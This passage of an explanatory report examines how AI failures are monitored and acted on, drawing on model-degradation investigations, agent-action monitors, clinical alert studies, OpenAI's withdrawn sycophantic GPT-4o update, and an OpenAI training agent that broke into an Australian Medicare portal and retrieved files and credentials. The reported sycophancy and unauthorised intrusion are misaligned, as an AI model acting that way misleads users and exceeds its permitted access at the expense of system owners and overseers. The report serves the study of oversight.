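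Neither staff use nor evaluations reproduced the problems at first, partly because some staff didn't use the public version of Claude Code and two unrelated experiments hid the reasoning bug. That bug appeared only after an hour's break, so replaying short, fresh sessions could not have triggered it either. A replay set therefore has to go through the same software as customers' requests and include some long and interrupted sessions.

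OpenAI, which had withdrawn a model update earlier in 2025, investigated similar complaints about its programming agent, Codex. *Ghosts in the Codex Machine* (Tibo, 2025) reports that the Codex team found a combination of smaller faults and gradual changes in behaviour, but no single large fault. The team may have missed at least one other fault. *Ghost in the Codex Machine* (johnzfitch) says that a security feature released on 1 October 2025 caused a fault that lasted until its author reported it in January 2026. This is one user's account of his own discovery, though it links to the report and the repair.

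All these investigations started with complaints. Providers have less reason to publicly report faults they caught before anyone else noticed, so these cases don't prove that internal monitors rarely work.

### Following an agent's actions

An agent can cause harm through a series of steps that each look acceptable. For example, it may read a confidential file, summarise it and email the summary to a client. *SAFETYDRIFT* (Dhodapkar and Pishori, 2026) presents a monitor for such sequences. At each step it records the most sensitive data the agent has read so far, the most powerful tool it has used, and whether its actions can be undone. Fixed rules turn these into one of five risk levels, the last of which is a violation.

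From earlier runs, Dhodapkar and Pishori estimated how often agents move from each level to each other level in one step. If the matrix P holds these probabilities, the chance that an agent now at level i commits a violation within h steps is

[Pʰ] at row i, column "violation".

They estimated a separate matrix for each of four types of task. In research and communication tasks, an agent at the "mild" level had an 85% chance of a violation within five steps. In system administration and debugging, the chance was below 5% at every level. The monitor raises an alarm when the chance of a violation passes a threshold set for that type of task.

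Claude Sonnet carried out 40 invented tasks in a simulated environment, for a total of 357 runs. On 72 runs set aside for testing, the monitor caught 36 of 38 violations (94.7%), on average 3.7 steps in advance, and gave false alarms in 4 of 34 safe runs (11.8%). A judge model that examined one step at a time caught 52.6% of the violations and gave false alarms in 38.2% of the safe runs.

A much simpler rule, flagging every communication and data-handling task before it starts, does equally well. It catches 180 of the 186 violations in the full data (96.8%) and wrongly flags 20 of the 171 safe runs (11.7%), because all the communication runs and 80% of the data-handling runs ended in a violation, compared with 3 or 4% of the others. The results therefore don't show that following the agent's steps adds anything to knowing its task. The definition of a violation is also crude. An email sent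 after the agent has read sensitive data counts as a leak even if it contains none of that data, as Dhodapkar and Pishori acknowledge, so some of the judge's apparent misses may have been correct.

*Online Monitoring and Corrective Steering of Programming Agents* (Liu, Dehghan and colleagues, 2026) used real bug reports from public software projects, although the agents worked on them as benchmark tasks. The paper's system, LivePlan, uses fixed rules to check for ten patterns, such as repeating the same action, submitting a repair without testing it, or spending more than a set number of steps in one phase. It queries a stronger language model for advice on the next step only when a rule fires. It can also block the riskiest actions. The table shows the share of bugs that agents fixed on the harder of two benchmarks.

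| Model doing the work | No monitor | Rules with standard advice | Adviser consulted every five steps | LivePlan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 21.8% | 25.0% | 28.8% | 34.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 13.2% | 18.9% | 26.1% | 28.4% |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 52.5% | 54.2% | 54.5% | 58.0% |

Across both benchmarks, LivePlan raised the success rate by 5.0 to 15.2 percentage points. It also did less damage than regular consultation. On the harder benchmark, when the adviser stepped in every five steps, the agent failed to fix 11 to 17 bugs per model that it had fixed by itself, compared with 2 to 7 under LivePlan.

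Part of the gain could be luck, because the same agent may fix a bug in one run and fail in the next. Liu and colleagues therefore ran the unmonitored agents twice and kept only the bugs with the same result both times. The gains on these bugs were 3.4 to 9.9 points, only about 60% as large as the full results, though Liu and colleagues call them comparable. Some reduction is natural, since the excluded bugs include the borderline cases where advice helps most. The best of the three models gained least, so newer and stronger models might gain even less.

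Liu and colleagues don't give a detection or false alarm rate, but their figures allow a rough estimate of the false alarm rate. With MiniMax-M2.5 on the harder benchmark, LivePlan called the adviser in 83% of runs, and without the adviser the model fixed 52.5% of the bugs. Even if LivePlan called the adviser in every run that would have failed, it must also have done so in at least two-thirds of the runs that would have succeeded. That rate is acceptable when a false alarm costs a few cents of advice, but it would not be if each alarm called a person.

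*Nautilus Compass* (Wang, 2026) describes software that tries to detect when a programming agent starts to ignore its user's earlier instructions. The software scores each new prompt by its similarity to short descriptions of good behaviour minus its similarity to short descriptions of bad behaviour. But the prompt comes from the user, so the score measures what the user asks for, which may be quite different from what the agent does.

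The tool's AUROC was 0.92 on 100 prompts written to test it. It had been 0.84 before Wang's last improvement, which added examples based on the test prompts the tool had got wrong. Wang also claims 0.83 on prompts from real sessions in the abstract, but writes in the body of the paper that those results are still to come.

Wang also tested whether the alerts change behaviour, using 20 prompts on each of six language models. A judge model scored the replies from 0 to 1, and the average rose from 0.83 to 0.84, a difference easily explained by chance. The score for one of the four kinds of behaviour, refusing to go along with made-up past agreements, rose from 0.80 to 0.87 (p ≈ 0.03), but this would not be significant after a Bonferroni correction for four comparisons.

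*Agent Drift* (Rath, 2026) reports the most alarming numbers, with the least evidence behind them. Task success falls from 87.3% to 50.6% when a group of cooperating agents drifts, and the first signs appear after a median of 73 interactions. These figures come from 847 simulated workflows, not from running real agents, so the decline reflects the assumptions in the simulation. The comparison is also partly circular, because Rath classes a system as drifting when it scores low on an index of twelve measures that already include human intervention and conflicts between agents, and then reports that drifting systems have more of both.

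None of these four studies seems to have been independently replicated yet, and none measured a monitor's detection and false alarm rates on agents in ordinary use.

Other researchers are looking for signs that appear before an agent's work gets worse. *Measuring What Persists* (2026) proposes an early-warning signal based on an agent's outputs, but by its own account, the padding in its test conversations confounds the evidence. In *Toward Measuring Structural Drift in LLM Communication Loops*, Hafez, Nazeri and Wei (2026) measure how much each message helps predict the next one, given the message before it. The measure fell by 87–92% when they swapped messages with others from the same conversation, so it does respond to broken connections between messages. However, their logs contained no real faults, and they did not test an alarm threshold or detection delay.

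### How much of the older toolkit still works

Rath's index for agents relies largely on established statistics, including a chi-squared test on how often an agent uses each tool and the Kullback–Leibler divergence for the settings it chooses. Rath nevertheless argues that established monitoring is inadequate for agents because a true answer is often unavailable and behaviour has many dimensions. The first problem is not unique to agents, since a bank may also wait years to learn whether borrowers repay.

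The six changes in Anthropic's two accounts provide a more practical test. The right-hand column is a judgment made in hindsight.

| What went wrong | Trace it left | Established check that might have found it |
|---|---|---|
| Requests reached the wrong servers | Request length and server type in the logs | A rule that short requests go to standard servers |
| Foreign characters in replies | Share of English conversations with Thai or Chinese characters | A control chart on the outputs |
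| The most probable word vanished | Different results from the same calculation on another kind of chip | Repeating a sample of calculations elsewhere |
| Less reasoning by default | A slight loss of quality in tests | A limit on quality agreed with users beforehand |
| Reasoning deleted at every turn | More requests that couldn't reuse stored results | A control chart on the logs |
| A limit on the length of answers | A 3% drop in one evaluation | Replay with a broader set of prompts |

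Four of the six left a trace that software could have found without judging any answers. The right rule is much easier to name afterwards, and a provider that charted everything in its logs would get many false alarms. Still, the first rule is a measurable condition, like the hospital's list of 14 wards, and somebody could have written it before the longer-input servers went live.

The false-alarm calculations also carry over, but false alarms are a bigger problem for agents because a task can have many steps. A monitor with a 1% chance of a false alarm at each step will interrupt 18% of normal 20-step tasks. Designers therefore have to set the threshold for a whole task, as Dhodapkar and Pishori did when they counted false alarms per run.

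The older tools help least with ordinary wrong answers. If the shop's chatbot tells customers in fluent English that they have 60 days to return a jacket when they have 30, nothing in the logs looks unusual. The shop has to grade conversations to find the error. A daily audit like the one described earlier can take two weeks to detect a modest rise in errors, and the provider might release another version in the meantime.

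## Do people act on what monitors report?

Suppose a system handles 10,000 cases a day and fails badly in 10 of them. A monitor with 90% sensitivity and a 2% false-positive rate flags 9 of the failures and about 200 of the 9,990 normal cases. Only 9 of its 209 alarms, or about 4%, are real. Reviewing each alarm for five minutes would take more than 17 hours a day, while dismissing them all unread would be right about 96% of the time.

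| Situation | Real alarms a day | False alarms a day | Share that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| As above | 9 | 200 | 4% |
| The monitor catches every failure | 10 | 200 | 5% |
| The false-positive rate falls to 0.2% | 9 | 20 | 31% |
| Failures become ten times as common | 90 | 198 | 31% |

The person reading the alarms benefits a lot from fewer false positives but hardly at all from higher sensitivity. The last row is useful to a team too busy to read everything. If failures become ten times as common, the daily total rises from 209 alarms to 288, an increase of more than five times the normal day-to-day variation if the cases are independent. So the team can detect a large deterioration by counting alarms, although the count won't identify the failed cases.

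How people react to alarms like these depends on their experience with the monitor. *Alert fatigue* means that people respond less to alerts after receiving many that didn't matter. *Over-reliance* means that they accept an automated system's output without checking it, and assume nothing is wrong when it raises no alert.

### How clinicians respond to alerts

Most of the measurements come from hospitals, where software records both the alert and what the doctor did next. These alerts usually warn about a patient or a prescription, so they are only indirect evidence of how people respond to warnings that a model is failing.

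*Overriding of Drug Safety Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (van der Sijs, Aarts and colleagues, 2006) reviewed earlier studies and found that doctors overrode 49% to 96% of alerts. Many overrides are sensible, for instance when a patient has taken the same two drugs together for years, but a doctor who overrides 90% of alerts has little time to think about the rest.

In *Effects of Workload, Work Complexity, and Repeated Alerts on Alert Fatigue in a Clinical Decision Support System* (2017), Ancker, Edwards and colleagues looked for the causes of alert fatigue in the records of 112 primary care clinicians. With each additional reminder in a visit, clinicians became 30% less likely to accept a reminder. If that effect compounds, four extra reminders reduce acceptance to about a quarter of its original level. Acceptance also fell by 10% for every five-point rise in the percentage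 of reminders that were repeats. The study was observational, and visits with many reminders probably involve sicker patients and less spare time, so the number of reminders may not explain the whole effect.

Clinicians respond to some automated warnings. TREWS, a system that warns of sepsis (a life-threatening reaction to infection), prompts them to record whether they agree with each alert. At five US hospitals, Henry, Adams and colleagues (2022) found that clinicians evaluated 89% of its alerts and confirmed 38% of those they evaluated. In a companion study of 6,877 patients with sepsis, those whose alert a clinician confirmed within three hours had an adjusted in-hospital death rate 3.3 percentage points lower than the other patients. Quick confirmations weren't assigned at random, and clinicians may confirm faster when a case is obvious or the ward is well staffed, so the alerts may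 account for only part of the difference.

### The Epic sepsis model

A better-known sepsis model comes from Epic, whose electronic record system many US hospitals use. Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021), in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients*, tested it on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan in 2018 and 2019. The model's AUROC was 0.63, below the 0.76 to 0.83 that Epic had reported.

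At a threshold within Epic's recommended range, the model flagged 6,971 stays, or 18%. Only 843 of these patients (12%) had sepsis, and the model missed another 1,709 who did. Doctors had also recognised many of the 843. The model flagged only 183 patients with sepsis who hadn't received antibiotics in time, or one for every 38 flagged stays. The study didn't measure how clinicians responded, but they might understandably stop checking the alerts.

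The pandemic then changed the mix of patients. Wong and colleagues counted the model's alerts at 24 hospitals in the three weeks before and the three weeks after each health system's first COVID-19 case, in *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals Before and During the COVID-19 Pandemic* (2021). Daily alerts rose by 43%, from 953 to 1,363, although the hospitals had 35% fewer patients. The share of patients who triggered an alert rose from 9% to 21%. COVID-19 causes some of the same signs as sepsis and can lead to it, so it's unclear how many of the extra alerts were false.

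The University of Michigan switched the alerts off in April 2020, as Finlayson, Subbaswamy and colleagues describe in *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence* (2021). People did act in this case, in response to the volume of alerts. The health news outlet STAT reported in October 2022 that Epic had since revised the model and advised hospitals to train it on their own patients before using it. The 2021 figures therefore describe an old version.

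A model can pass its performance test and still produce alerts of this kind. *AI Monitoring*, from the Institute for Healthcare Improvement (IHI), describes a model that predicted which heart failure patients would return to hospital. The data scientists considered it acceptable because its AUROC was above the usual threshold. An oversight committee then asked how often the model's flags were right, and learned that most were wrong. IHI expects a care team to ignore such alerts if only one or two out of ten flagged patients are readmitted. This is plausible, but IHI gives no data on what the team did.

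### Watching for rare events

Someone who intends to check every alarm may still miss real ones. In Mackworth's *The Breakdown of Vigilance during Prolonged Visual Search* (1948), volunteers watched a pointer move around a blank dial for two hours and reported its occasional double jumps. They missed about 16% of the double jumps in the first half-hour and more than a quarter after that. This decline is a reason to keep monitoring shifts short.

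Rarity causes errors too. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (*Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches*, 2005) asked volunteers to look for a tool among pictures of other objects. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half of the displays contained one, but 30% when only 1% of displays did, partly because they gave up searching sooner. In the opening example, real failures cause 4% of the monitor's alarms, so its reviewers are near the difficult end of this range. Reading a conversation log is a different task from searching a picture, so the exact rates won't transfer.

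Over-reliance is the opposite problem. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to assess 50 mammograms, each with a suggested rating that supposedly came from an AI system. They deliberately made the suggestion wrong for 12 of the images. The least experienced radiologists gave the correct rating in 79.7% of cases when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. The most experienced did better, at 82.3% and 45.5%, but were still often misled. Some of the 12 images may have been harder to read, but probably not by enough to explain the 60-point gap among the least experienced.

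A team could make the same mistake with a monitor that is usually right. An engineer whose dashboard has been green for a year may dismiss a nurse's complaint. The more reliable the monitor seems, the fewer people will check whether a shift in the data has disabled it.

### What engineers say about their alerts

Most evidence about the engineers who run machine-learning systems comes from interviews. For *Operationalizing Machine Learning* (2022), Shankar, Garcia and colleagues interviewed 18 engineers who worked on products such as chatbots, self-driving vehicles and financial software. Engineers complained of too many false alarms, and one estimated that about 90% of alerts needed no immediate action. Many teams put a different engineer on call every week or two, so the person who received an alert might never have seen that part of the system fail.

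Zimelewicz, Kalinowski and colleagues (2024) surveyed 188 practitioners in 25 countries for *ML-Enabled Systems Model Deployment and Monitoring* and found that many models in production had no monitoring at all. Respondents also had trouble choosing metrics and often had to build their own tools. In the 2025 focus groups described earlier, teams relied heavily on colleagues who noticed odd outputs. Naveed and colleagues conclude from the 136 studies they examined that research on monitoring methods often overlooks the challenges practitioners face.

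All of this relies on what engineers remember and are willing to admit. Records of closed alerts would be better evidence, but companies rarely publish them.

### The flattering GPT-4o update

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT, despite its own testers' doubts. It withdrew the update within days. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how this happened. The update made the model *sycophantic*, meaning it flattered users, endorsed their doubts and anger, and encouraged impulsive decisions.

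Before the release, the automated evaluations generally looked good. In an A/B test, which gives the new version to a small share of users and compares their reactions with everyone else's, people seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off. OpenAI had no evaluation for sycophancy among its release checks, so nobody could quickly confirm or dismiss the testers' impression. The company decided to trust the positive results. Then events moved quickly:

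- On Thursday 24 April, OpenAI began to roll out the update, and it finished the next day.
- Over the weekend, staff watched usage and feedback. By Sunday they could see that the model was not behaving as intended.
- Late on Sunday night, they changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the damage.
- On Monday 28 April, they began to restore the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

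The favourable metrics were weaker evidence than they looked, because OpenAI had added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the model's training signals and also used such ratings to judge the A/B test. A model that had learned to please people would do well in both training and the test. The testers were a more independent check, but they had no power to stop the release.

OpenAI's published rules for its models, the Model Spec, already discouraged sycophancy, as Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at the company, told Fortune (2025) before the withdrawal. Like the hospital's original sentence about intended use, the rule lacked measurable conditions.

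OpenAI responded quickly after the release. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, so feedback arrived within hours, and OpenAI could fall back on the previous version. A hospital with 400 patients a day would have needed much longer to collect the same amount of evidence.

OpenAI has since promised to block launches on the basis of qualitative signals even when A/B tests look good. How well that works depends on how often testers doubt updates that turn out to be fine, which the company doesn't report. Suppose one update in 20 is bad, and testers doubt 80% of bad updates and 30% of good ones. Then only about 12% of the updates they doubt would be bad, so a doubt would justify a few days of targeted testing, though not necessarily cancelling the release.

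### An agent in the Medicare portal

In June 2026, an OpenAI agent broke into a website that publishes statistics on Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The agent was an experimental model in internal training and evaluation, without the full safeguards of a public product, so this isn't a case of drift in a deployed system. The incident is unusually well documented, though, because the Australian government later released almost 100 pages of emails and text messages. The timeline comes mostly from Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026).

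| Date in Australia, 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 19 June (18 June in the US) | The agent, asked to research medical spending, gets into the portal and retrieves non-public files |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team records the incident during a review of past runs |
| 10 September, 2:42 am | OpenAI emails an address that Services Australia, the agency in charge, keeps for tip-offs from the public |
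| 11 September, 2:12 pm | Agency staff find the email in a daily sweep of the inbox |
| 15 September | The agency confirms that the portal has a vulnerability |
| About 19 September | The Prime Minister's office and the national cyber security officials learn of the breach |
| 24 September | The Prime Minister, Anthony Albanese, announces it |

About 92 days passed between the breach and the news reaching the Prime Minister's office. OpenAI took up to 54 days to find the incident and another 29 to send the email, and the Australian agency took nine more to tell the top of government. A monitor that caught the agent immediately would have removed the first 54 days, but not the 38 that passed after OpenAI found the incident.

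OpenAI began the review only after its agents attacked the software platform Hugging Face in July. It attributed the gap between August and September to "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*. Jason Kwon, its chief strategy officer, told a parliamentary hearing on 6 October that staff had seen the matter as technical and wanted to contact their technical counterparts, according to KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’*.

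The extra weeks of checking didn't produce an accurate warning. The email to Services Australia reported no evidence that the model had accessed credentials, but OpenAI's statement of 28 September, reported in IT-Online's *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026), lists credentials among the things the model retrieved. An earlier email that described the findings as provisional would have been more useful, because the agency could have begun to close the vulnerability in August.

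Albanese said the investigation would examine why Australian government systems had missed the breach, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026). Kwon agreed at the hearing that the breach might never have come to light without OpenAI's email, as Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* (2026) reports.

The damage seems to have been small. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had accessed patients' records, and in Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* the deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, calls the impact "relatively minor". Staff might have moved faster if they had suspected a theft of medical records, but the agency took almost 36 hours to read the email and could not judge how serious the matter was until it had.

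OpenAI apologised in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026) and changed its procedure. Kwon told the hearing that it was better to inform people "even with partial information", according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026). The company now monitors models in real time during training, with an alarm for unauthorised use of the internet. Kwon said this let OpenAI report another breach to the New South Wales government within 48 hours, according to KBC. That is much faster than 83 days, but it is a single case, and the company was under intense scrutiny at the time.

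### Which remedies have been tested

Hospitals have most directly tested the remedy of showing fewer alerts and ranking them. *Tiering Drug–Drug Interaction Alerts by Severity Increases Compliance Rates* (Paterno, Maviglia and colleagues, 2009) compared 71,350 alerts at two hospitals that used the same information about drug interactions. Clinicians complied with 29% of alerts at the hospital that ranked them by severity, compared with 10% at the other. For the most severe alerts, compliance was 100% at the first hospital and 34% at the second, but the first hospital's software didn't let clinicians continue with those prescriptions. The hospitals may also have differed in other ways.

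Ranking alarms helps only if the score puts real failures near the top. If a team can read 60 of the 209 daily alarms and picks them at random, it will see between two and three of the nine real ones on average. If a ranking puts eight of the nine in the top 60, the team will see all eight. The team should also read a few low-ranked alarms at random, because otherwise it may not notice when the ranking stops working.

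The GPT-4o withdrawal and Michigan's decision on sepsis alerts both depended on someone with the authority to switch a system off. These are only examples, and no controlled study seems to have compared organisations that give staff this authority with ones that don't.

Software can block an action instead of only warning against it. Strom, Schinnar and colleagues (2010) randomly assigned 1,981 clinicians to receive either a near-total block or an ordinary warning when they tried to prescribe two drugs that interact dangerously. The clinicians abandoned the order after 57% of the blocks and 13.5% of the warnings. But the researchers ended the trial early because the blocks delayed treatment that four patients needed. A monitor that automatically withholds a model's scores could be just as effective and cause the same kind of harm, so staff need a quick way to override it.

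**Naming an owner** is common advice, but there is little direct evidence for it. IHI reports that some health organisations make three people jointly responsible for each model: a clinical lead, a data scientist and an IT professional. Together they have the knowledge to interpret an alarm, but each may assume another will respond, so one of them should have the final decision. Rao and colleagues still list who should monitor as an open question in the field. The Medicare email shows what can go wrong without a named recipient, but a single case can't show how much a named owner would help elsewhere.

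The support for drills with planted faults comes from the laboratory. In *Low Target Prevalence Is a Stubborn Source of Errors in Visual Search Tasks* (2007), Wolfe, Horowitz and colleagues tried several ways to stop people from missing rare targets, and most failed. Short practice sessions with many targets and immediate feedback did work, and the benefit lasted when targets became rare again. Airport security does something similar, using software to insert images of weapons into X-rays of real luggage.

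In the opening example, planting 20 known failures a day among the 209 alarms would raise the share of alarms worth catching from 4% to about 13%. The team could also measure how many failures the reviewers recognise, which it can't learn from alarms that nobody has checked. Reviewers should learn whether a case was planted as soon as they have decided on it. No published trial seems to have tested such drills on teams that monitor AI systems.

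**Automated first review.** A model can read the alarms before people do. Suppose it discards 90% of the false alarms and keeps 95% of the real ones. Reviewers receive about 29 alarms a day instead of 209, and 30% of these are real. If they recognised 60% of the failures in the long list and recognise 80% in the short one, they catch 6.8 a day instead of 5.4, even though the first review discards some real failures. If the shorter list doesn't make them more careful, the first review saves time but slightly reduces how many failures they catch.

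Google DeepMind's cascade of a probe and a language model, described earlier, is evidence that automated stages can work well together, but its test didn't include human reviewers. Rao and colleagues also consider the balance between automated and human-checked monitoring unsettled.

Companies are using automated review anyway because there is too much for people to read. OpenAI is using AI models to review about 50 petabytes of logs, according to Information Age. KBC reports that Anthropic's head of safeguards told the same hearing that the company had reviewed "hundreds of millions of transcripts" and found no similar breaches in Australia. The strength of that evidence depends on the share of real breaches the review would have caught. Neither company seems to have published that share, though each could estimate it by planting simulated breaches in a copy of its logs.
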